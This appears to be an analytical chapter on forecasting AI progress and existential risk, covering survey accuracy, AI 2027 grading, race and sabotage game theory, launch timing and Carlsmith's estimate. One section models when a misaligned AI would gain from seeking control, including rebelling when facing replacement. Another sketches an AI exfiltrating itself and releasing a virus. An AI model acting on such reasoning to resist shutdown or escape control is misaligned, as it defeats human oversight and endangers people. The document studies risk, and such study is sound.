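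Hardly any of the long-range forecasts in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues can be checked yet, but one about mathematics probably can. They asked when AI would be able to solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, without further human input. The date by which respondents gave this a 50% chance was 2047 or later. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 solved one of the seven.

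According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search, so that proof does not strictly meet the definition. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture may come closer. Even so, AI very nearly did in three years what researchers had expected to take at least 24. They were also wrong to expect that AI would write a bestselling novel 20 years before it solved such a problem.

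### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, makes predictions that people can check much sooner, because it gives figures for the following few months as well as a story about superintelligence. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compares those figures with what happened. It gives each measure a pace, where 1 means the measure advanced as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means half as fast.

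Overall, they estimated that progress was running at about 0.65 times the scenario's pace, so what the scenario fits into 12 months takes about 18. In July 2026 they raised the preliminary figure to about 0.75, or 16 months. The result depends partly on how they averaged. They got 0.65 by grouping similar predictions. Treating each prediction separately gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84 on the February data, but they considered these averages a worse guide.

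| Measure | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue, at its latest rate | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Date when the leading AI company was worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The coding forecast was further off than it looks from the final score alone. Models started at 72%, and the scenario predicted a gain of 13 points, but they gained only 2.5.

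AI's time horizon, the length of coding task it could complete 80% of the time, grew at 0.66 times the pace shown in the published graph but 1.04 times the pace in a central run of the forecasting model at the scenario's speed. The two predictions differ because an error in the graph made its curve rise faster than the model implied. The graph is the fairer test of what the public was told, since it is what readers saw in April 2025. The corrected curve is the better test of whether the model works, although anyone who corrects a forecast after seeing the results has to show that the results did not influence the correction.

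Lifland and Kokotajlo also judged most of the scenario's descriptions to be on schedule. The scenario had predicted that companies would advertise AI agents as personal assistants but few people would use them, and that coding agents would meanwhile start to transform programming. These judgements deserve less weight than the numbers, which others can check in a public spreadsheet. Forecasters can be generous when they assess their own descriptions, as Kurzweil was, and "start to transform" is easy to satisfy.

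If progress continued at 0.65 times the scenario's pace, takeoff would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected it somewhat later, between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they thought growth in computing power and staff would slow. Nine months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic led their group to bring its dates forward again.

### Whether the errors lean one way

Failed predictions of human-level AI have almost always been too early. This is to be expected, because a prediction that is too late can't be proved wrong until human-level AI arrives. The pattern is therefore not, by itself, a good reason to add years to new forecasts.

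Forecasts of smaller milestones are a fairer test, because many of those events have now happened. Forecasters in the tournament and on the mathematics question expected them much later than they occurred. Forecasts for 2025 were closer, with some too high and others too low. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey of 421 people conducted between November 2024 and January 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast on benchmarks related to AI research was mostly accurate. Lifland and Kokotajlo add that these forecasters expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, compared with an actual score of 81%, but underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two.

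There is therefore no simple correction. Predicting later dates because the Dartmouth forecast was too optimistic would have produced even worse results than the superforecasters' in 2022, and anyone who then expected faster progress would have overestimated coding scores in 2025. It is better to allow for larger errors in both directions, as Armstrong and colleagues recommended after finding that every predictor they studied was overconfident.

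### From benchmarks to superintelligence

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the tournament's 38 near-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks. People often treat a good near-term record as a reason to trust someone about superintelligence, but in this tournament the accurate forecasters were about as worried as the inaccurate ones.

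This does not prove that skill at near-term forecasting is useless. Only a few of the 38 questions concerned AI, and a forecaster could do well by expecting little to change, which is a poor way to forecast an intelligence explosion. But near-term accuracy is relevant to only part of the estimate. The superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%. Each figure combines the chance that someone builds a sufficiently powerful AI with the chance that it then kills everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that a superforecaster had put these at 38% and 1%. Correcting a large error about the speed of AI progress might raise the first number to 76%, which would double the total to 0.76%. To reach 3%, the superforecaster would also have to raise the second number, and an AI's success at Olympiad problems is little evidence for doing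 so.

Similarly, *AI 2027*'s successful forecast of OpenAI's revenue supports its picture of the industry in 2025, but is very weak evidence for its account of the goals superintelligent systems would later have.

### Why most claims about behaviour have no score

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so forecasters can't check their claims about how one would behave and don't get the feedback that Shanteau thought good judgement needs. Tests on existing systems provide some feedback, but only on weaker versions of these claims that apply to less capable systems.

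Many of the claims would be hard to score even afterwards. If someone says only that an AI could seek power, no behaviour would prove them wrong. Forecasts of small probabilities are also hard to score. The superforecasters gave people a 99.6% chance of surviving until 2100, and the AI experts gave them 97%. If people do survive, that would shift the odds towards the superforecasters by less than 3%, which would barely help anyone choose between the two forecasts.

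Vague wording also makes forecasts hard to check, even when they have a date. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers how likely it was that some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. The median answer was below 50% for only one trait, taking actions to attain power. The groups of agents that acquired resources and internet access in the summer of 2026 may already be an example of it, 17 years early, but they may not count if "power" means power over people.

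The tournament's organisers avoided this kind of argument about artificial general intelligence by asking whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that it exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

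## Working out the strategic options of states, developers and AI systems

People act on forecasts of superintelligence long before anyone can check them. A company that expects a rival to build a superintelligent AI next year may hurry, and a government that expects the same may try to stop both companies. Researchers use game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, to predict such choices.

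A game-theoretic model specifies the players, their options, what they know and how much they value each outcome. The modeller looks for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no player could do better by changing only their own choice. This method can be used before the technology exists, because the players respond to what they expect it to do. But nobody can observe how much a government would value controlling a superintelligence, so modellers have to assume it, and the main result often follows from one or two such assumptions.

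### Racing at the expense of safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

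A high µ means skill matters much more than recklessness. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/µ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains *ε* × *s* × *e*/µ. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of *ε*, so it loses *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

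s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With µ = 2 and *e* = 1, two teams take every precaution. Five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, which gives a 60% chance of disaster. If the five teams had only half as much enmity, they would choose 0.8, and the chance would fall to 20%.

With µ = 2 and *e* = 1, the formulas for the other cases give a surprising result, which is that knowledge makes the race more dangerous:

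| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

When capabilities are public, the leader knows how close the runner-up is and can react to a close race, unlike teams that know nothing about capabilities. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.5. The runner-up could win by choosing just under 0.2, and at full enmity it would prefer a 20% chance of its own success to a rival's victory. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster.

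One exception is that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when skill and enmity both matter little (a risk of 67% rather than 78% for two teams with µ and *e* at 0.5). Another is that extra teams can slightly reduce the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

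The danger in this model depends on the assumption that a team always gets faster by cutting safety. A commenter on *AI arms race*, a discussion of the model, objected that an AI may need some safety to be effective in the real world. If customers and researchers can't use an unreliable system, some safety work helps a team win. The model also leaves out agreements between teams, though Armstrong and colleagues suggest that building trust or merging projects could lower the risk.

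### How a lead becomes dominance

A race is most dangerous if the winner takes everything. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead that would let one project or state dominate the world. Whether the first project to reach superintelligence would have such a lead depends largely on the speed of takeoff. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* explains that a laboratory a year behind stays about a year behind while progress is steady. If progress accelerates sharply, the first laboratory to automate its research could get many years' worth of progress ahead.

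Suppose one project has a six-month lead. Its AI is 1.4 times as capable as its rival's if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

Even the larger gap might not be decisive, because a state with nuclear weapons on hidden submarines could still retaliate. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish two levels of advantage. A cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's infrastructure would give its owner great power but leave nuclear deterrence intact. A "strategic monopoly" would defeat deterrence too, for example by locating every submarine or shooting down every missile. They think a superintelligence could lead to such weapons by speeding up all military research. But the leader would need time to build them, and rivals could use that time to catch up, steal the model or attack. A lead is therefore decisive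 only if it lasts long enough for the leader to turn research into usable military power.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage a rival's project to build superintelligence. If the rival loses control of the superintelligence, every other state is in danger, and if it keeps control, it can dominate them. They conclude that a state that foresees sabotage should not start such a project. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and argue that it already exists between the leading AI powers.

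"Superintelligence Strategy" describes how a state could escalate against a rival's AI project, first by spying on it, then by covertly sabotaging training runs, then by openly launching cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally by bombing it. The paper argues that defence is impractical because data centres above ground can't withstand hypersonic missiles, while underground ones would take three to five times as long to build and would still be exposed to hackers and disloyal staff.

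Whether a rival would attack depends on what it believes, and a government that doubted superintelligence was coming would do nothing. Suppose a rival values avoiding subjugation or destruction at 100, sabotage would halve the chance of that outcome, and the risk of war from sabotage counts as a loss of 10. Sabotage is then worthwhile if the rival thinks the project has a 30% chance of ending in its ruin, since the gain is 15, but not if it thinks the chance is 10%, since the gain is only 5.

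MAIM assumes that states will recognise a dangerous project in time and fear it enough to risk war. Nuclear deterrence requires less judgement because a nuclear attack is easy to recognise. An intelligence explosion driven by better software could happen in existing data centres, with nothing new that satellites could detect. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that most AI companies are easy to spy on, and they recommend inspections to make spying less necessary.

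Secrecy is another difficulty. They point out that training runs often go wrong anyway, which helps to hide sabotage. But a state that blames its failed run on a software bug learns nothing about what will happen if it tries again. They therefore want each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge, even if particular attacks stay secret.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising but argues that it would probably slow AI progress rather than stop it permanently, and that it could lead to military escalation. If projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, states could disrupt them only with missiles, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable. The first objection does little to weaken the case for MAIM, since Hendrycks and colleagues do not want the standoff to last for decades. Escalation is a more serious problem. Their recommendation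 to put data centres far from cities would limit the deaths from a strike but might also make leaders more willing to order one.

### How long to wait

Whether states should want a delay at all depends on what they would lose by waiting. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers only the interests of people alive today. On average they have about 40 years left to live. If a superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old permanently, they would have about 1,400. If *x* is the chance that it immediately kills everyone, launching it increases life expectancy when

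(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If a superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

A choice between now and never is unrealistic, so Bostrom also lets safety research reduce the risk over time. Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but people who die that year can't benefit from it. Let *m₀* be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m₁* the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and *k* the rate at which safety work reduces the risk (about 0.105 for a reduction of 10% a year). His assumptions imply that it is best to launch once the risk has fallen to

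(m₀ − m₁) / (k + m₀)

| Yearly reduction in risk | Launch once the risk is | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Fast safety progress makes a long wait unnecessary, while very slow progress usually makes waiting pointless.

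The best time to launch also depends on how people value their future. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year. In the table, the best choice is to launch at once, but if people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, launching at once is again the best choice in the model.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to launch, because they can then study the system itself. In many of his scenarios, it is best to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years. If tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, he recommends basing the launch decision on their results instead of fixing a launch date in advance.

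His basic model probably overstates the harm of waiting, because its death rate is 2.5% a year at every age. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.75% of the world's population a year. At that rate, with risk falling 10% a year, the best time to launch would be when the risk reached about 6%, not 19%. From a starting risk of 20%, the wait would grow from 8 months to about 11 years, or somewhat less because people alive today would die at a higher rate as they aged.

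The assumption that only living people count matters even more. Bostrom acknowledges that even a very long delay that makes extinction less likely can be worthwhile if future generations count too. An earlier analysis, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent, but that selfish actors who want to survive should accept a higher risk.

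A commenter on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* feared that people would quote the paper to support faster AI development, although it assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse its standpoint all things considered, but that it could be part of a more complete view. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström treats the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

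### Proposals to slow down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow AI development without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators inside companies, and would limit how fast AI can improve AI. Under this limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build the next.

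Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. It is also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

Amodei disputes the race model's assumption that safety only slows a team down. He writes that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few do, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. However, he admits that commercial competition also pushes companies to cut safety, and that Anthropic speeds up the whole field by staying ahead.

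A company that waits alone gives up part of its lead, and in the race model a leader with a smaller lead takes fewer precautions. If a law required the wait, the company would not lose ground to competitors under the same law. This may explain why Anthropic's voluntary wait is so much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI begins to improve itself. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, and six of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter, since researchers could keep working with older models. By Bostrom's reasoning, a short wait could still be worthwhile if the company used it to test the new model and was willing to hold the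 model back.

In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls this a recommendation, not a prediction. About 170,000 people die each day, so about 620 million would die during those ten years, or nearly 8% of the people now alive. Even if a superintelligence could have saved all of them, the delay would save lives overall if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 8 percentage points.

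The plan assumes that both governments will see the danger and that each can check that the other is keeping its promise. Toby Ord thinks an agreement is more plausible than people assume, since gradual progress would make the threat visible to everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues are sceptical, because armed forces want many of the capabilities that an agreement would restrict. They think a treaty would fail without verification and the threat of force. A reader of *AI 2040* doubted that political leaders would accept its view of AI by 2028, and thought the American government might take over the AI companies instead.

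### When an AI system would gain from seeking control

A misaligned AI system may have strategic choices of its own. Let *p* be its chance of succeeding if it tries to take control, and let *W*, *F* and *C* be the values it places on winning, failing and complying. If it maximises expected utility, it gains from trying only if

p × W + (1 − p) × F > C

With *W* = 1, *F* = 0 and *C* = 0.3, it needs *p* to be above 0.3. In general, *p* has to be above (*C* − *F*)/(*W* − *F*). The table keeps *W* at 1 and changes the other values for illustration:

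| Situation | F | C | The system tries if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Compliance is worth more | 0 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Failure is worse | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.53 |
| Developers will replace the system even if it complies | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Arguments for convergent power-seeking are mostly meant to show that, for a wide range of goals, a system would do better by successfully taking power than by complying. That is not enough to predict that it will try to take power, because a system that expects to fail may still prefer to comply. Developers can discourage an attempt by using better security and monitoring to lower its chance of success, making failure worse for the system, or making compliance more attractive.

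The chance of success also changes over time. A system that expects to become more capable can improve its odds by waiting. One that expects its developer to replace it within months may have no better opportunity later, so it could try even when its chances are poor. People would be more likely to catch such an attempt, and they might then be more wary of later systems.

The inequality applies only to a system with goals that extend beyond its current task. Because *p* is the system's own estimate of its chance of success, an overconfident AI might try when it had almost no chance, and an underconfident one might not try when it had a good chance.

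### Making compliance more attractive

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that under existing law, a misaligned AI gains almost nothing by complying. The AI is its developer's property, and the developer has good reason to shut it down or retrain it once a better-aligned replacement is available. Threats of further punishment would do little to deter it, because it already expects to lose everything it wants.

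They represent the situation as a prisoner's dilemma between "humans" and "AIs". Each side can attack the other or ignore it. For humans, attacking includes shutting an AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. For AIs, it means permanently disempowering people. In each cell, the first number is the humans' payoff and the second is the AIs':

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
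| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 instead of the 3,000 each would get if neither attacked. The exact figures don't matter as long as their order stays the same. The result depends on the assumption that a side gains more by attacking a peaceful opponent than by living alongside it.

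Salib and Goldstein argue that a promise not to shut AIs down would not prevent conflict between people and AIs. People could break the promise later, and it would benefit AIs only at people's expense. The two instead propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies can. An AI could then trade a cancer cure, for example, for computing power to use as it liked. A contract against all-out war would be useless, since the losing side could not sue afterwards, but many small trades would give both sides something to lose by fighting.

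Suppose that trade adds 4,000 to each side's payoff from peace. Each side then gets 7,000 by keeping the peace and 5,000 by attacking a peaceful opponent, so peace becomes an equilibrium. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium too, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by staying peaceful. Trade therefore makes peace possible, but each side still has to trust the other to choose it. If trade added less than 2,000, attacking would still be the better choice.

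Salib and Goldstein use comparative advantage to argue that people could still offer something to an AI that was better than them at everything. Suppose an AI could design 100 drugs or repair ten machines in an hour. Each repair would mean giving up ten drug designs, so the AI could gain by paying a person to do the repairs, even though the person was slower. This shows that some trade would be better for the AI than none, but the AI might gain more by taking the land and energy that people use, or by building cheap robots to do the repairs.

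The AXRP podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025) discusses further problems, including whether companies could profit from AIs with rights and whether such rights would be compatible with safety measures. A company that could not keep what its AI earned would have less reason to build it. Safety measures often restrict an AI's freedom, which makes rebellion harder but can also make compliance less attractive.

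Critics also worry that property would make a misaligned AI more powerful. Suppose an AI values compliance at 0.3 and has a 20% chance of taking control, so it complies. If owning property raised the value of compliance to 0.5 but also raised its chance of taking control to 60%, it would do better by rebelling. Some critics would therefore refuse to give AIs rights until developers had good evidence that the systems were aligned.

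A bargain's success also depends on how much the AI values having more than people offer. Suppose people offer it 1% of the world's resources. If the value it places on resources grows in proportion to their quantity, complying is worth 1% as much as taking everything, and it would rebel if its chance of success were above 1%. If the value grows with the square root of the quantity, that threshold rises to 10%. If the AI wants little more than the 1%, complying is worth nearly as much as taking everything, and it has almost no reason to rebel. Nobody knows which case would describe a misaligned AI.

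Salib and Goldstein limit their claim that rights would restrain AI to systems of moderate power, which would run a real risk by attacking people. Some superintelligences might belong to this group if people could still threaten them or offer them something useful. A system almost certain to win a conflict would comply only if compliance were worth almost as much to it as control, and by then people might have nothing that valuable to offer.

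## Combining the arguments into one estimate

The overall probability of catastrophe depends on whether an AI system would gain from seeking control, whether someone builds the system, gives it the wrong goals and puts it to use, and whether people then fail to stop it. Forecasters usually put such conditions in order, estimate the probability of each assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiply the estimates.

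### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, worked out the best-known estimate of this kind. It concerns AI systems that make plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. These systems could fall well short of superintelligence. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability of coming true by 2070, assuming that the ones above it do:

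| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
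| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost its power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% | 5.1% |

Each figure is a judgement. Carlsmith gave the fifth premise only 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is very far from the defeat of humanity. He gave the fourth no more than 65% because he expected smaller accidents to warn people first. Thorstad's objections to arguments from instrumental convergence mainly target the third and fourth premises.

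In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. Small changes to those figures can double the result. If 65% becomes 75%, 80% becomes 92% and 40% becomes 46% wherever they appear, the product is 10.4%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he said that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood.

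One advantage of the chain is that a reader can update part of it. The first premise looks much more likely in December 2026 than it did in 2021. Someone who now treats it as certain, and agrees with Carlsmith about everything else, gets 7.9%.

### When multiplying gives too low a figure

Eliezer Yudkowsky calls one common mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy". A forecaster splits an event into many stages, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them. The result is too low because the stages are less independent than they look.

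Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe requires four stages, and that controlling AI is either hard or easy, with equal probability. If it is hard, each stage has a 90% chance of happening. If it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Someone who considers any stage by itself will correctly give it 50%. But once the first stage has happened, control is probably hard, so the next stage is much more likely:

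| Stage | Considered by itself | Given the earlier stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 82% |
| 3 | 50% | 89% |
| 4 | 50% | 90% |
| Product | 6% | 33% |

Carlsmith's premises are explicitly conditional, so his method is sound in principle, but he acknowledges that it is hard to fully imagine what one would believe if the earlier premises had come true. For instance, by the time AI had caused a trillion dollars of damage, governments would already have failed to prevent several smaller disasters, so a forecaster should have less confidence in those governments than today.

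Reluctance to give very high probabilities has a similar effect. If ten stages each have a 99% chance, the product is about 90%. A cautious forecaster who never goes above 90% for a single stage would get at most 35%.

A chain of premises also covers only one route to the result. Carlsmith's premises leave out systems built from scientific curiosity without a strong incentive, and he would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit them. Other routes can add much more. If one route has a 5% chance of leading to catastrophe and two other independent routes have 10% each, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 23%.

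Carlsmith replies that a shorter argument can leave its conditions unstated, and that some events do require many things to happen. As a check, he restated his case with three premises, which he gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is fairly weak confirmation, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises and tried to keep his numbers consistent.

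### When a story seems too likely

Detail can also push an estimate up. Imagine a story in which an AI copies itself out of a company's data centre, earns money online, hires a laboratory under a false name, obtains a dangerous virus and releases it in many cities. If each of the five steps has a 70% chance, given the ones before, the whole story has a 17% chance. A reader who finds every step believable may think the whole story is about 70% likely.

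Each added detail makes the story easier to picture but can only lower its probability. People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge a detailed story to be more likely than a vaguer claim that includes it. Here the vaguer claim is that AI causes a catastrophe somehow, whether in this way or another. The 17% is therefore too low as an estimate of the probability of any AI catastrophe, and a flaw in one step refutes only this version of the story.

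### When the stages are themselves uncertain

In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates gets a much lower figure than Carlsmith's by accounting for the uncertainty in each conditional probability. His best estimate of the risk from out-of-control AI is about 1.6%, and he thinks the risk is more likely than not below 3%. He argues that averages mislead when the possible values differ by several orders of magnitude.

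Suppose a catastrophe requires two stages, and each independently has a probability of either 90% or 10%, with equal chances. This gives four equally likely cases, in which the overall risk is 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%. Someone who doesn't know which case is real should give catastrophe a probability of 25%, the average of the four, even though the risk is below 10% in three of them. The average is the relevant number for an insurer, or for a government choosing a policy today. The spread between the cases suggests that research into which one is real could change the estimate a great deal.

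### Allowing for a faulty argument

A forecaster can do every calculation correctly and still start from a false assumption. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an argument implies a 1% risk and has an 80% chance of being sound, and the risk is 20% if it is unsound. The estimate is 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.2, or 4.8%, most of which comes from the possibility that the argument is unsound.

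The correction matters most for tiny probabilities. Ord and colleagues imagine a report that puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the report is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it is flawed, the corrected estimate is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Their main test case was the claim that experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could not destroy the Earth.

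One in a thousand is a generously low estimate of the chance that the report's argument is flawed. "Probing the Improbable" cites a study which estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and another which found that 11% of statistical results in a sample from two leading journals were flawed. It recommends asking separately whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model built on it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. For AI, a mistaken theory is probably a bigger danger than bad arithmetic, since people still disagree about whether to model such systems as agents with goals.

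The same correction pulls very high estimates down. If an argument implies a 95% risk and has a 0.8 chance of being sound, and the risk is 20% if it is unsound, the estimate is 80%. A second argument reduces the correction if it is independent of the first. If two independent arguments each imply a 1% risk and each have a 0.8 chance of being sound, the chance that both are unsound is 4%, and the estimate falls from 4.8% to about 1.8%. Arguments about AI are seldom this independent, because many share assumptions about agents and training.

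The formula also needs a number for the risk if the argument fails, which is often the hardest part to estimate. With 5% instead of 20% in the original example, the answer would be 1.8%, and with 50% it would be 10.8%. The forecaster has to get this number from somewhere other than the argument itself.

### Details of the case or reference classes

One possible source for the estimate is a reference class. In a talk on AI safety, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski argued that worry about superintelligence looks suspicious from the outside, because people have often believed that the world was about to be transformed, have nearly always been wrong, and have in many cases harmed themselves by acting on the belief. He also gave arguments about superintelligence itself. One was that greater intelligence does not guarantee victory, since the Australian army tried to kill large numbers of emus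 in the 1930s and the birds outmanoeuvred it.

MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* accepts that an idea's resemblance to a cult's is some evidence against it, but holds that this evidence loses most of its weight once one has examined the arguments. For example, many people have wrongly believed that they could fly, but someone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason and ignored the physics would have lost. The response answers the emu example by arguing that repeated encounters favour the side that learns. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, for instance, but now use traps, poison and birth control.

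The Wright brothers are a convenient example because everyone knows they succeeded. A person who had backed every inventor with a plausible design for a flying machine would have lost most of the bets. How far good arguments should outweigh a bad reference class depends on how much more often they accompany true predictions than false ones. Suppose one prediction in 100 from this class comes true. If arguments this good are ten times as common among the true predictions as among the false ones, the probability rises from 1% to about 9%. If they are a hundred times as common, it rises to about 50%.

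Details are more convincing when someone can check them. Cegłowski also argued that existing AI consisted of fairly simple mathematical objects trained on a lot of data, which did not seem likely to lead to self-improvement. MIRI conceded that this might be true. That argument has become much weaker since METR found that AI is now speeding up AI research, but the finding does not change the resemblance to earlier prophecies.

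Carlsmith uses both kinds of reasoning. After going through his premises, he lists two doubts unrelated to them. Visions of the future as specific as his usually turn out wrong, and most of the people he discusses the subject with already share his concern. He tried to allow for both in his probabilities, but only "hazily".

### Why two groups of forecasters stayed apart

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a test of whether longer and better discussion would bring the two sides of these disagreements closer together. In April and May 2023, 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking to one another. All the concerned participants were experts in relevant fields, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters.

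The median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% in the concerned group and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. Many participants did not attribute even these changes to the arguments they had heard.

The organisers considered four explanations for the disagreement. Lack of effort or understanding did not fit well, since the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median concerned participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's case. Different expectations about the next few years explained little. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The organisers calculated that learning the answer should narrow the 22.7-point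 gap by only about 1.2 points.

Expectations about the more distant future explained much more of the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% and 90%. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The groups gave fairly similar chances, 40% and 30%, of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years. This category was broader than extinction, so they may still have disagreed about the long-run chance of extinction.

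The remaining explanation was a difference in general outlook. Sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when humans reached new continents and many large mammals died out. Both starting points are reference classes, so both groups were drawing on history. Neither class fits AI closely. Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice, and that chimpanzees, unlike AI developers, did nothing to shape the species that overtook them.

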